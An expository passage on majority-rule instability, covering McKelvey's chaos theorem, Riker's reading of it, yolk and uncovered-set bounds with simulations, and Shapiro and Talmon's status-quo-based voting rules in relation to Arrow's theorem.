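McKelvey proved that certain chains exist, but his theorem does not specify how likely a group is to follow one or who makes the proposals. In the triangle example, the chair knows all three ideal points, chooses every proposal and faces voters who support any gain, however small. Miller lists the chair's knowledge and the voters' support for any gain as conditions for the control that McKelvey described. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* that McKelvey also assumed voters who ignore later votes. They prove, however, that a chair who can adapt each proposal to the votes so far may prevail even over voters who look ahead.

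The chair must also be free to bring in new policies. Lassota and colleagues' statement of the theorem requires "the addition of an appropriate set of intermediate policies". If the group could choose only between the centre and (18, 2.31), the centre would win every time.

The intermediate policies can be far from what any voter wants. In the sixth vote above, the policy moves 36 units, more than four times the length of the triangle's side, but ends up less than 4 units further from the centre. B and C vote for the move, though it brings the policy less than 0.1 units closer to each one's ideal point. This chain would be impossible if the two issues were sums of money that could not be negative, or if a constitution excluded such distant policies.

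Chains also get longer as the median lines come closer to meeting at a single point, because one vote can increase the policy's distance from c by at most twice the distance from c to the median line it crosses. Feld, Grofman and Miller measured how close the lines come to meeting with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line, and concluded that it is much easier to move a group towards the centre than away from it.

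The name "chaos theorem" obscures these limits. Law & Liberty notes that readers, including some academics, take it to mean that majority rule produces random and unpredictable policies. Under the theorem, though, a chair with full control of the agenda would lead the group to the chair's own favourite policy, so anyone who knew that policy could predict the result. The outcome is harder to predict when many members can make proposals, and the theorem does not cover how members would choose their proposals.

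Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, made a similar point about a committee whose decisions move about without any visible pattern. The pattern may be that each decision matches the ideal point of the chair, and that the members take turns in the chair. They also pointed out that an unbeaten policy is not a forecast either. In one of their examples, four voters choose among five options and rank them as follows:

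- the first voter: x₁, x₂, x₅, x₃, x₄
- the second voter: x₂, x₃, x₅, x₄, x₁
- the third voter: x₃, x₄, x₅, x₁, x₂
- the fourth voter: x₄, x₁, x₅, x₂, x₃

Here x₁ beats x₂, x₂ beats x₃, x₃ beats x₄ and x₄ beats x₁, each by three votes to one. Option x₅ ties with each of the others, two votes to two. It is the only option in the core, but it cannot replace any other, so the group ends up at x₅ only if it starts there.

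### How the theorem became a verdict on democracy

By 1980 the results of McKelvey, Schofield and Linda Cohen had unsettled many political scientists. Fiorina and Shepsle described two reactions. Some scholars, including McKelvey, treated cycles as a fact of political life and worked out how a committee chair could exploit them. Others feared that if "anything can happen", politics has no regularities for science to explain.

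William Riker, who built up the political science department at the University of Rochester where McKelvey studied for a doctorate, drew the most influential conclusions. In *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, Riker (1980) argued that the search for an equilibrium of tastes, an outcome that follows from people's preferences alone, had failed. He concluded that researchers should study institutions, such as the rules about who may propose what. He did not think institutions were a permanent solution, because they are themselves "congealed tastes" and people who dislike the results can try to change them. He therefore called institutions "unstable constants".

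Two years later, in the book *Liberalism Against Populism*, Riker applied the results to democracy. He wrote that when there is no Condorcet winner "anything can happen", and that there is no "small" set of probable outcomes (the paragraph is reprinted by Econlib). He used "populism" to mean the belief that voting reveals a will of the people that the government should carry out. If voting reveals no such will, the government has nothing to carry out. Riker wrote that populism therefore fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty", in a passage quoted at the start of Ingham (2013). He still defended elections as a way for citizens to remove officials.

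Riker's second reason, besides cycles, was that different voting methods can select different winners from the same preferences. According to *Can populism be defended?*, a paper on Riker and his critic Gerry Mackie, he argued that a method that lets a cycle emerge has no equilibrium, and that a method that suppresses the cycle gives an "arbitrary" result. By "arbitrary" he meant that the result, though not random, cannot reflect the true structure of the voters' preferences, because another equally reasonable method would have given a different one.

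McKelvey's theorem supports part of this argument. When one cycle contains the whole policy space, the outcome of a series of majority votes is no evidence of what the group wants, because a different series could have produced any other policy. On the triangle, (18, 2.31) wins its last vote unanimously, and someone who saw only that vote might think it an excellent policy.

All three voters still prefer the centre to (18, 2.31), even though a cycle contains both policies. The theorem therefore does not show that the majority has no will. Majorities can reject many policies in favour of a specific alternative, even if they cannot agree on a single best one. The theorem also does not support Riker's remark about probable outcomes, because most votes could end in a small central area even though every policy is reachable. Grofman argued against reading McKelvey's result as a power to "make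 virtually anything possible".

Fiorina and Shepsle argued that the error was to treat a feature of a model as a feature of the world. "Equilibria and disequilibria are properties of models", they wrote, and whether they describe real committees had yet to be shown. They agreed with Riker that research should turn to the other features of democratic institutions, which must determine the outcome if majority preferences alone do not.

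In *Is Democracy Impossible?*, Mackie criticised the historical part of Riker's case, which concerns American politics before the Civil War. In his view, Riker's general argument rests on examples that show only that cycles are logically possible. It is much harder to show that real voters had preferences that would produce a cycle.

Even where cycles do occur, they may not be a defect. Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part II* compares the theorem with James Madison's argument that a large republic protects minorities because no single faction has a lasting majority. Suppose three equal factions have to share a tax:

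- They begin with one third each.
- Two of them then agree to pay one sixth each and leave the third faction with two thirds.
- The third faction can offer one of the two a still lower share, and together they can shift most of the tax to the other.

A new coalition can overturn any division of the tax, so no faction has to expect to pay the most forever. If one faction had a permanent majority, it could impose two thirds of the tax on the minority, and that policy would be stable.

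Madison also saw the harm in unstable laws. In *Federalist* 62 he asked what merchant would invest in a new trade that might soon become illegal. Law & Liberty concludes that stability is good or bad depending on the policy it preserves. Likewise, any rule that makes the status quo harder to replace protects unfair policies along with fair ones.

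## Geometry and simulation: how large the instability is

McKelvey's theorem applies equally to all groups without a core. These include both the three voters of the triangle and the group of five after one voter moved by 0.1, although the three disagree far more. Researchers distinguish such groups by measuring how far a single vote can move the policy away from the centre.

### The yolk

The usual measure of the instability is the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. John Ferejohn, McKelvey and Edward Packel introduced it in 1984. Its centre, c, generalises the median to two dimensions, and its radius, r, measures how far the median lines are from meeting at one point. If they do, r is zero and c is a Condorcet winner.

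In the triangle example, the three sides are median lines. Every other median line goes through one corner and between the other two, so it passes nearer to the centre than the sides do. The yolk is therefore the inscribed circle, with radius 8/(2√3), or about 2.31. For the five voters, after the move of 0.1, the median lines nearly meet at the origin and the yolk's radius is about 0.025.

The yolk limits what one vote can do. If x beats y, x lies between y and y's mirror image in a median line. As noted earlier, a vote that crosses a median line can add at most twice the line's distance from c. No median line is more than r from c, so if y is at a distance d from c,

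distance of x from c ≤ d + 2r.

Put the other way round, a policy beats every rival that is more than 2r further from the centre.

### How many votes an agenda needs

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, applied this bound repeatedly to show that a series of k votes can end at most 2kr further from c than it began. In the triangle, one vote can add at most 4.62 units to that distance. The chair's earlier seven-vote agenda ended at (18, 2.31), which is 14 units from the centre. Three votes starting from the centre can move policy at most 13.86 units away, so the chair needs at least four.

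Four votes are enough if the chair chooses the proposals well. The chair can propose (7.9, 4.6), which B and C support, then (0.1, 9.1), which A and C support, then (0.1, −9.0), which A and B support, and finally (18, 2.31), which B and C support. With the five voters, reaching a policy only 5 units from the centre would take at least 100 votes. Neither group has a core, but a chair has much practical power only over the three voters in the triangle.

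Moving towards c is easy whatever the size of the yolk. A single vote can bring the group to c from any policy more than 2r away. Feld and colleagues also prove that the group can reach any policy nearer to c than the status quo in at most two votes. A chair who wants an extreme policy therefore needs a long agenda, while any member who can make a proposal can bring the group back towards c in one or two votes.

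An efficient long agenda also crosses the policy space again and again, in longer and longer jumps, because the policy must jump to the far side of the yolk to gain nearly 2r in distance from c in one vote. A rule against large changes would block such a route. The bounds that Feld and colleagues use imply that one vote can raise the square of the distance from c by at most 2r times the length of the step. The table applies this limit to their example, with a yolk of radius 1 and steps of at most 6 units.

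| Distance from c before the vote | Greatest distance after it, any step allowed | Greatest distance after it, steps of at most 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 7 | 6.08 |
| 10 | 12 | 10.58 |
| 30 | 32 | 30.20 |

Moving from 2 to 30 units out would take at least 14 votes without the limit on steps and at least 75 with it. Feld and colleagues suspected that on a plane such a limit stops outward movement at some distance, but they did not try to prove it.

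The opposite rule, a minimum size for each change, can create stability where there was none. Feld and Grofman, in *Stability induced by no quibbling*, showed that if every proposal must differ from the status quo by at least a distance m greater than 2r, no permitted proposal can beat a policy within m/2 − r of the centre. In the triangle, a minimum change of 6 units would make every policy within 0.69 units of the centre unbeatable. The rule would block small improvements as well as small steps in a cycle.

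According to Feld and colleagues, Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally puts the status quo last on the agenda, so the surviving proposal must beat it in the final vote. The best the chair can then do is pick a favourite from the status quo's win set, and the outcome is at most 2r further from the centre than the status quo. For a single decision, this is much the same protection that Shapiro and Talmon want from keeping the status quo on the ballot. Over k separate decisions, however, the status quo moves each time, and the limit is again 2kr.

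These limits hold even for a chair with all the advantages that McKelvey assumed. The true limits can be tighter, because these use only the yolk and not the exact positions of the voters. In Feld and colleagues' example of an equilateral triangle, a policy a little under 4r from the centre might be two votes away by the 2r rule, but it is at least three votes away.

### The uncovered set

The yolk limits movement but does not identify the policies a group is likely to choose. To identify them, political scientists have often used the uncovered set, which Miller proposed in 1980. A policy x covers y if x beats y and every policy that y beats. The uncovered set contains the policies that no other policy covers.

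Suppose two parties each offer a policy and the majority chooses between them. If x covers y, then x defeats y and every policy that y defeats, so a party that wants to win has no reason to offer y. Majority voting can also take the group from any policy to any uncovered one in at most two votes. *In Search of the Uncovered Set* (Miller 2006) lists several other competitive processes that appear to lead to uncovered policies, including open agendas and bargaining between coalitions. A later section describes experiments that tested this prediction on real committees.

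McKelvey proved in 1986 that, with Euclidean preferences, the uncovered set lies within 4r of the yolk's centre, c. By the 2r rule, any policy that beats c is at most 2r from c. If y is more than 4r from c, every policy that beats c is therefore more than 2r nearer to c than y is, and so beats y by the same rule. Since c also beats y, c covers y.

The uncovered set is not a core, so the group may keep moving within it. It also does not confine a chair who can introduce proposals one at a time to voters who do not look ahead. The chair in the triangle example reached (18, 2.31), well outside the set.

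For small groups the prediction can be very weak. Miller reports that in 1987 Hartley and Kilgour worked out the exact uncovered set for three voters. If the ideal points form an equilateral triangle, the uncovered set is the whole triangle, including the corners. The prediction then rules out (18, 2.31) but does not favour the centre over a voter's ideal point. Miller found that with more than about 15 voters spread more or less at random, the uncovered set is usually a compact area reaching about 2r to 2.5r from the centre, well inside McKelvey's bound.

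### Simulated electorates

How much all this restricts majority rule depends on the size of the yolk, for which there is no simple formula. Researchers have therefore drawn ideal points at random and computed the yolk for each draw. *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games* (Miller and Godfrey 2008) collects the early results. David Koehler drew ideal points uniformly from a square with sides of 10 units, and Simon Hug extended this to larger groups. The last column of the table uses the 2r rule to give the fewest votes that could move a policy 5 units from the centre, the distance from the middle of the square to its nearest edge.

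| Number of voters | Draws | Mean yolk radius | Fewest votes to move 5 units out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0.66 | 4 |
| 51 | 25 | 0.52 | 5 |
| 75 | 25 | 0.44 | 6 |
| 701 to 1,001 | 20 | about 0.175 | 15 |
| 2,001 | 1 | about 0.10 | 25 |

Miller and Godfrey added 670 draws, half from a square and half from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, each with between 3 and 2,001 voters. The yolk varied a great deal from draw to draw in small groups and very little in large ones. It shrank steadily as the group grew beyond about seven voters.

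For a normal distribution of voters, Miller gives an expected radius of about 0.11 standard deviations with 101 voters (one more than the US Senate) and just under 0.05 with 435 (the House of Representatives). Moving the policy three standard deviations from the centre, to the edge of the electorate, would therefore take at least 14 successive votes with 101 voters and at least 30 with 435.

The win set of the central policy also shrinks. In the triangle, the policies that beat the centre form three petals with a total area of 11.6, compared with 27.7 for the triangle. With 435 voters drawn from the normal distribution, all the policies that beat the yolk's centre fit inside a circle with a radius of 0.1 standard deviations. The circle covers about 0.1 per cent of the area within three standard deviations of the centre.

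A larger group is less likely to have a core, or unbeaten policy, but it is easier to predict. Tovey, in *The Probability of Majority Rule Instability in the 2D Euclidean Model*, proved that for an even number of voters the probability of having no core tends rapidly to 1 as the group grows. For an odd number, the probability is always 1. As the group grows, the gains that a majority can find by leaving the centre also become very small.

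### What depends on the assumed electorate

Both the square and the normal distribution are "centred", meaning that every line through the middle has half the voters on each side. Tovey (2010), in *The almost surely shrinking yolk*, proved that if the underlying distribution is centred, the yolk's radius tends to zero as the sample grows. The radius does not tend to zero if the distribution is not centred, for example when voters concentrate at three points that are not on one line.

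Voters spread evenly over the triangle are not centred either. The median lines furthest from the triangle's centre are those parallel to its sides, 0.28 units away, so the yolk's radius is 0.28 whether there are a million voters or a billion. Reaching (18, 2.31) from the centre would take at least 25 votes instead of 4. If a third of the million voters were at each corner, as three disciplined parties might be, the group would behave like the original three voters.

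Legislators cluster by party. Bianco, Jeliazkov and Sened (2004), in *The Uncovered Set and the Limits of Legislative Action*, developed a simulation method that estimates the uncovered set from legislators' ideal points and applied it to the US Congress. Using the paper's diagram of the House elected in 1998, Miller found that the yolk took up about 1.2 per cent of the area spanned by the members' ideal points. That is roughly 45 times the share expected under a normal distribution, though Miller measured the printed diagram with a ruler.

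Two parties of nearly equal size also push the yolk off centre. Suppose 218 members cluster on the left and 217 on the right. A vertical line through the gap has 218 members on one side, more than half, so it is not a median line. The vertical median line must touch the inner edge of the left cluster, and the yolk must touch that line. The predicted outcomes therefore lie close to the majority party, not midway between the two. If one member moved from the left cluster to the right, the yolk would jump across the gap.

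Even so, Miller found that raising the threshold for change from 218 votes out of 435 to 230 stabilises the simulated House, giving it a core whether members form one normal cluster or two polarised ones. The two-thirds rule that guarantees a core for every electorate on a plane would require 291 votes. The gap between 230 and 291 indicates how untypical the worst cases are.

Some published yolks may be too small for a different reason. McKelvey's original method checks only the median lines that pass through at least two ideal points, which keeps the computation short. In *On the Approximability of the Yolk in the Spatial Model of Voting*, Hu and Bailey (2024) showed that, with an odd number of voters on a plane, this shortcut can understate the radius by up to half and misplace the centre by any multiple of the true radius. With an even number of voters, or with three or more issues, the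 computed radius can be close to zero when the true one is not.

One of their examples has six voters at (2, e), (2, −e), (−2, e), (−2, −e), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), for small e. The vertical lines through (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both have half the voters on or beyond them, so they are median lines, and the yolk's radius is 1. But each line passes through only one ideal point, so the shortcut leaves them out and, with e = 0.1, gives a radius of about 0.1. The error is rarely large in big random samples, because the two radii converge as the number of voters grows. It matters most for committees, where instability is also greatest. Miller and Godfrey's software checks for such cases and corrects them.

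### How often cycles appear among a few candidates

Elections usually offer a few candidates, not every point on a plane. The 2r rule implies that a candidate who is more than 2r nearer to the yolk's centre than every rival beats them all. When the yolk is small, one candidate will often be that much nearer, and so be a Condorcet winner among the candidates even though the policy space as a whole has none.

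Simulations support this. Accurate Democracy's *Different uses for voting* lists results in which 76 per cent of elections had a Condorcet winner when every ranking of the candidates was equally likely, and 98 or 99 per cent had one when voters' positions on the issues were normally distributed. Many calculations of the frequency of cycles assume completely random rankings, which makes cycles look much more common than they are among voters with positions in a policy space. Barbaro and Kurella found evidence of a majority cycle in only one of 253 real elections.

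The share of elections with a Condorcet winner is an imperfect measure of cycles, because ties can also prevent a winner. Of the 480 simulated elections in *Map of Elections* (2024), drawn from many different models, 264 (55 per cent) have a Condorcet winner. Nearly all the elections with voters in a cube of three or more dimensions have one, but only about half of those with voters on a line or in a square do. Preferences on a line are single-peaked, so cycles cannot explain the result there, but ties between two middle candidates can. Many of the elections in the square may also lack a winner because of ties.

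The rarity of cycles among listed candidates does not limit what a proposer can do by adding new options. In every group without a core, some policy beats the most central candidate, and the size of the yolk determines how far away that policy can be.

All these simulations also keep the same voters throughout. In *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games*, Lageschulte and Nishimura (2026) let the members of a group vote on who may belong to it, and assume that each possible membership would produce the policy at the centre of its yolk. Suppose the members differ only on a left-right line, and a small party that is neutral between left and right joins and raises a second issue. The yolk's centre moves straight off the line, away from every member on it, so they all vote to expel the newcomers. A party that sides with the left or the right can gain enough allies to stay. Lageschulte and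 Nishimura also show that a series of such votes can return the group to its original membership after any number of steps.

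## Proof: voting on a list of proposals with the status quo always on it

Most groups vote on a short list of proposals, not on every point of a policy space. The proposals on a list can still form a cycle, but the group can compare each with the status quo before comparing them with one another. This idea predates Shapiro and Talmon's work.

### Earlier uses of the status quo

Richelson (1984), in *Social choice and the status quo*, looked for voting rules that never leave a majority worse off, meaning that they never select an option that would lose a majority vote against the status quo. Shapiro and Talmon repeat one of Richelson's examples, in which a common rule does exactly that. Nine voters rank three proposals, a, b and c, and the status quo, s:

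- three voters: a, s, b, c
- four voters: c, s, a, b
- two voters: b, s, c, a

Under plurality voting, where each person votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins, c gets four votes, a three and b two. But five of the nine voters prefer the status quo to c. The status quo also beats a by six to three and b by seven to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. It would get no votes even if it were on the ballot, because it is nobody's first choice, so the voting rule has to compare each proposal with it directly.

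One of Richelson's rules, described in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002), does this with points. Each voter gives a proposal one point if they prefer it to the status quo, minus one if they prefer the status quo, and zero if they are indifferent. The status quo has zero points, and the option with the highest total wins. In the example, a has −3, b has −5 and c has −1, so the status quo wins. Richelson also applied such a rule repeatedly and found that the results depend heavily on the starting policy.

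In Bernard Grofman's 1985 model, voters expect a politician to move policy only part of the way from the status quo to the promised position. Merrill and Grofman (1998) restate the model in *Conceptualizing voter choice for directional and discounting models of two-candidate spatial competition*. Suppose the status quo is 1 on a line, two candidates promise −3 and 4, and voters expect each to get halfway. Voters then compare −1 with 2.5, and the dividing point between the candidates' supporters moves from 0.5 to 0.75. A candidate who wants voters to expect a policy of 3 has to promise 5. *Demanding more than what you want* uses the same idea in a newer model of elections, where platforms are pledges that politicians fulfil as far as their abilities allow.

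Grofman's model makes voters' choices more realistic, but it does not remove cycles. If voters discount all promises equally, they still choose the candidate whose expected policy is nearer. Three candidates whose expected policies are P, Q and R in the triangle example would beat one another in a cycle, just as the policies themselves do.

### Three requirements

Between 2017 and 2019 Shapiro and Talmon made the status quo a formal part of the voting rule. An ordinary rule picks a winner from the voters' rankings alone, but theirs also takes the status quo as an input, so the same rankings can give different winners under different status quos. They ask that the status quo be ever-present, always relevant and evolving.

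The status quo is "ever-present" if voters can always choose it, as in the earlier example of relocating a hospital. Shapiro and Talmon quote Clark Kerr, who wrote that "the status quo is the only solution that cannot be vetoed", and point out that organisers veto it when they leave it off the ballot. Voters should have this option even where nothing exists yet. Those choosing a site for a new hospital should be able to choose no hospital, and a country voting on several draft constitutions should be able to reject them all. For elections, Shapiro and Talmon adopt Charles Dodgson's suggestion of a fictitious protest candidate, whose victory would annul the result.

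"Always relevant" means that voters' rankings of the proposals depend on the status quo. *Incorporating Reality into Social Choice* (Shapiro and Talmon, 2018) gives the example of choosing a site for a public building. Voters who do not want to pay for new transport links will rank a site without any lower, and may rank it higher once a bus runs there. Rankings depend on the status quo partly because some changes cost more than others, so each voter has a separate ranking for every possible status quo.

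"Evolving" means that the status quo changes when the group adopts a proposal or outside events intervene. But the status quo and the rankings stay fixed during a single vote, which is what Shapiro and Talmon designed their voting rules for.

### Viable proposals

A proposal is viable if it beats the status quo, and a tie is not enough. This is the only advantage the definition gives the status quo, though a group can choose to give it more. *Safe Voting* (2020), which deals with electorates that may contain fake voters, adds imaginary votes for the status quo. In a group of 100, adding 20 imaginary votes means a proposal needs at least 61 real ones, which is equivalent to a supermajority threshold of 60 per cent.

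All of Shapiro and Talmon's 2019 rules begin the same way. If no proposal is viable, the status quo stays. If one viable proposal beats all the other viable ones, it wins.

These two steps resolve cycles when there are only two proposals. A cycle needs at least three options, so two viable proposals cannot form one. The two proposals and the status quo can form a cycle, but then only one proposal is viable. In the triangle with P in force, R drops out at the first step and Q wins.

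The outcome depends on the order of the comparisons. In the usual committee procedure, which Grofman describes in *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority*, the status quo comes last. R would then eliminate Q and lose to P, so P would stay in force although two of the three voters prefer Q. Supporters of P could cause this by adding R to the list. Shapiro and Talmon's 2018 rule also keeps P, because it retains the status quo whenever it belongs to the top cycle, the smallest set of options that each beat every option outside the set. The 2019 rule adopts Q, which loses to R, but a majority prefers P to R.

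With two proposals, a tie can still preserve a status quo that every member ranks below both. Suppose all four members of a committee prefer both x and y to the status quo, but two prefer x to y and two prefer y to x. Neither proposal beats the other, and the most cautious of the 2019 rules then keeps the status quo.

### Three viable proposals in a cycle

With three viable proposals, a cycle can form that does not include the status quo. Shapiro and Talmon's 2018 paper has an example with three voters and five options:

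- the first voter: a, b, c, d, e
- the second voter: c, d, a, b, e
- the third voter: b, e, c, a, d

Here a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. The next table shows how each option does against two possible status quos, d and e.

| Proposal | Votes for and against, status quo d | Votes for and against, status quo e |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| b | 2 to 1 | 3 to 0 |
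| c | 3 to 0 | 2 to 1 |
| d | | 2 to 1 |
| e | 1 to 2 | |

In both cases a, b and c are viable and form a cycle, so no viable proposal beats all the others. Shapiro and Talmon propose several ways to proceed.

| Rule | What it does if no viable proposal beats all the others | Result with status quo d | Result with status quo e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Keeps the status quo | d | e |
| Permissive | Elects any viable proposal | a, b or c | a, b, c or d |
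| Preference over the status quo | Elects the viable proposal with the largest majority over the status quo | c | b |
| Distance from the status quo | Elects the viable proposal nearest to the status quo | the nearest of a, b and c | the nearest of a, b, c and d |

The conservative rule is the easiest to explain, but it can block a change that everybody wants, as when it keeps status quo d although all three voters prefer c. The permissive rule always makes a change that a majority prefers to the status quo, but with status quo e it could elect d, although all three voters prefer c. The distance rule needs an agreed measure of how far apart two options are, such as the amount of money that must be moved to turn one budget into another.

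Many methods for resolving cycles compare the sizes of the majorities. Condorcet dropped the smallest one, and Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, describes a more elaborate method that more than 200 organisations were using by October 2026. If a group applied either method to the viable proposals alone, it would get a three-way tie, because all three majorities in this cycle are two to one. The preference rule separates c from the other two by comparing them with d, which is outside the cycle.

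Shapiro and Talmon also defend the preference rule by arguing that people find it easier to compare a proposal with the status quo than with another proposal, because they have to imagine only one of the two. If a voter misjudges one in ten comparisons between proposals, the chance of judging all three comparisons in a cycle of three correctly is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, and in a cycle of six it is about 53 per cent. Some cycles may therefore come from mistakes. This is a plausible reason to trust comparisons with the status quo more, but Shapiro and Talmon give no data on how often voters make either kind of mistake.

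Their treatment of ties is less convincing. They pick arbitrarily among proposals with equal majorities over the status quo, since voters would be "equally happy" with any of them, but equal majorities do not imply equal satisfaction. Suppose every voter prefers all the proposals to the status quo, three of the proposals (a, b and c) form Condorcet's cycle, and a fourth, d, comes immediately below a in everybody's ranking. All four have unanimous support against the status quo, so the rule could elect d even though everybody prefers a.

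The winner under the preference rule also depends on which proposals are on the list. With status quo d, the rule elects c. If somebody withdraws a, the cycle disappears, and b wins because it beats c. The second voter, whose favourite is c, therefore has a reason to propose a, despite liking it less than the status quo, because its presence changes the winner from b to c. Under the conservative rule, proposing a would keep d, which the second voter prefers to b.

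### The amendment agenda

A group does not need a computer to apply these rules. Shapiro and Talmon adapt the amendment agenda, in which proposals meet one at a time and the winner of each vote goes on to the next. They trace it to Ramon Llull, who described it in 1299. Llull's version always finds a Condorcet winner if there is one, but it cannot detect a cycle. Their conservative version has four steps:

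1. The group votes on each proposal against the status quo and discards those that fail to win. If none is left, the status quo stays.
2. The chair puts the viable proposals in any order. The first meets the second, the winner meets the third, and so on to the end of the list.
3. The last winner meets every viable proposal that it has not yet faced.
4. If it wins all these votes, the group adopts it. Otherwise the status quo stays.

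Formally, the second step begins with a vote between the status quo and the first viable proposal, but the group already knows that result.

Take status quo d and the order a, b, c. The first step removes e. Then a beats b, and c beats a. Llull's procedure would end here with c as the winner. But c has not yet faced b, and b beats it, so d stays. In the order b, c, a, the last winner is a, which then loses to c. In the order c, a, b, the last winner is b, which then loses to a. So d stays whatever the order, whereas with Llull's procedure the chair could have had any of the three by putting it last, as with the cycles discussed earlier.

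If some viable proposal beats all the others, it wins every vote from the moment it enters, so it reaches the last step and passes. If there is no such proposal, the last winner must fail to beat some viable proposal, which the group finds in the third step. With an even number of voters, the group must also count an earlier tie as a failure, because a tied proposal has not beaten its rival.

Suppose there are m proposals and k of them are viable, with k at least 2. The first step takes m votes, the second takes k − 1 and the third at most k − 2, which makes at most

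m + 2k − 3

votes in total. With ten viable proposals this is 27, compared with 55 if the group votes on every possible pair. For the other rules, only the last step changes. Under the preference rule, for example, the group adopts the proposal with the largest majority in the first step if the last winner fails.

Shapiro and Talmon's 2018 paper describes another procedure, based on approval voting, in which voters mark as many options as they like. Shapiro and Talmon interpret each mark as a preference for that option over the status quo. The option with the largest majority becomes the provisional status quo, the options that failed drop out, and the group votes again on the rest until none can win. In their simulations with four alternatives and random rankings, this took fewer than six votes on average.

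The procedure finds a Condorcet winner if one exists, but its winner can differ from that of the preference rule in the same paper. With status quo d, c wins the first round by three votes to none. In the second round b beats c, while a loses to c and drops out. The procedure therefore elects b, whereas the preference rule elects c.

### Arrow's theorem and a fixed alternative

Shapiro and Talmon's most ambitious claim concerns Arrow's theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions for a method that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

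- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everybody prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose every preference automatically becomes the group's.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how the individuals rank x and y.

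Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting on pairs fails only the second, because it can produce cycles. Copying one person's ranking fails only the fourth.

Groups often need only a winner, not a full ranking, so Le Breton and Weymark also give a version of the theorem about choices from lists. It has four conditions, which must hold whatever the voters' rankings:

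- **Consistency:** if the list gets shorter and some of the chosen options are still on it, the group chooses exactly those.
- **Independence:** the choice depends only on preferences among the options on the list.
- **Pareto:** the group never chooses an option if everybody prefers another one on the list.
- **Non-dictatorship:** the choice does not always come from one person's favourites.

These conditions are incompatible if there are at least three options and any finite list of them can come up, including every pair.

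Allan Gibbard, Aanund Hylland and John Weymark proved in 1987 that the four conditions are compatible if one option is on every list, as the status quo is in many committees. Whenever the group chooses between x and y, the status quo is also on the list, so a rule can use each proposal's result against the status quo without violating independence.

Their proof constructs such a rule from Richelson's points. The option with the most points wins. If several options tie, the one with the fewest votes against it wins. If there is still a tie, the first voter's preference decides, then the second voter's, and so on. The points depend only on comparisons with the status quo, so removing another proposal never changes them, and the rule is consistent. In the five-option example with status quo d, the rule elects c whether or not a is on the list. When a is absent, c still wins even though b beats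 both c and the status quo.

Letting the voters take turns breaking ties technically satisfies non-dictatorship, but it still gives the first voter a privilege. Another of the three authors' rules is for committees where both a motion and the status quo are always available. The voters' preferences between those two options determine which voter gets to choose. Every case therefore has a dictator, though not always the same one.

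Gibbard, Hylland and Weymark therefore replaced non-dictatorship with a stronger condition, anonymity, which requires the result to stay the same if voters exchange their rankings. The impossibility then holds again whenever there are at least three options besides the fixed one and any list containing the fixed one can come up.

The proof uses only cases in which everybody ranks the status quo last. Every other option then beats it unanimously, so the Pareto condition rules it out and comparisons with it give no information about how to choose among the rest. The group has to choose among at least three other options as if the status quo were absent. Any list of these options can come up, and voters can rank them in any way, so Arrow's theorem applies. One voter must therefore be a dictator in these cases, which means the rule does not treat voters alike.

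With only two proposals besides the status quo, the theorem does not apply. If the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent, the rule that lets the majority choose among the viable proposals meets all the conditions, including anonymity. Once there are three or more proposals, every rule has to give something up:

| Rule | Condition it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Richelson's points | Pareto | If everybody prefers x to y and y to the status quo, x and y tie |
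| Points with voters breaking ties in turn | Anonymity | The first voter's ranking counts for more in a tie |
| Conservative | Pareto and consistency | The group keeps d although everybody prefers c |
| Preference over the status quo | Consistency | Withdrawing a changes the winner from c to b |

The preference rule must also break ties carefully to meet the Pareto condition. Le Breton and Weymark call the results of the whole approach "essentially negative". Weymark proved the 1987 theorem with two coauthors.

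### The two claims about Arrow

In a 2018 paper, in a section titled "Reality Abrogates Arrow's Theorem", Shapiro and Talmon concluded from the five-option example that independence of irrelevant alternatives fails because the status quo is never irrelevant. In that example, the voters rank a, b and c the same way whether d or e is the status quo, but the preference rule elects c in one case and b in the other.

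Strictly, Arrow's condition compares two sets of rankings under one rule, whereas their example keeps the rankings and changes the status quo. The example can easily be repaired by keeping d as the status quo and having every voter swap d and e in their ranking. Each voter still ranks a, b and c in the same order, but the winner changes from c to b, so the preference rule does violate Arrow's condition.

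The example is consistent with the theorem, because Arrow proved that a method must break at least one of the conditions, and this rule breaks independence. The example does give a reason to think that independence is too strict when voters are choosing a replacement for an existing policy. But the list version of the theorem already allows for this, since its independence condition permits comparisons with everything on the ballot, and the anonymity result still holds.

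In the 2019 version of *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shapiro and Talmon made a weaker claim. They acknowledged that the 1987 rule has "visible dictatorial properties", that their conservative rule can override a unanimous preference, and that their other rules must violate anonymity, unanimity or independence. They did not mention consistency, which the preference rule violates when somebody withdraws proposal *a*.

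The change also affects what their work implies for democracy. In 2018 they considered it a major strength of their approach that it could overturn the criticism of democracy that Riker and his followers based on Arrow's theorem. The 2019 rules support the narrower reply that a group can always ensure it adopts only changes a majority prefers to the status quo. But when three or more such changes form a cycle, the winner still depends on the rule for breaking it, so Riker's objection about competing voting methods still applies.

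The rules for lists also leave out how much each voter would gain or lose from a proposal. Shapiro and Talmon include this when they extend their approach to policy spaces in 2026.

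## Proof: scoring proposals against the status quo in many dimensions

A voter's ideal point in a policy space determines their distance from every policy. In May 2026, Shapiro and Talmon used these distances to score each proposal. They write that this scoring "sidesteps these impossibilities" (Plott's and McKelvey's theorems) however many issues the group decides at once.

### How the rule works

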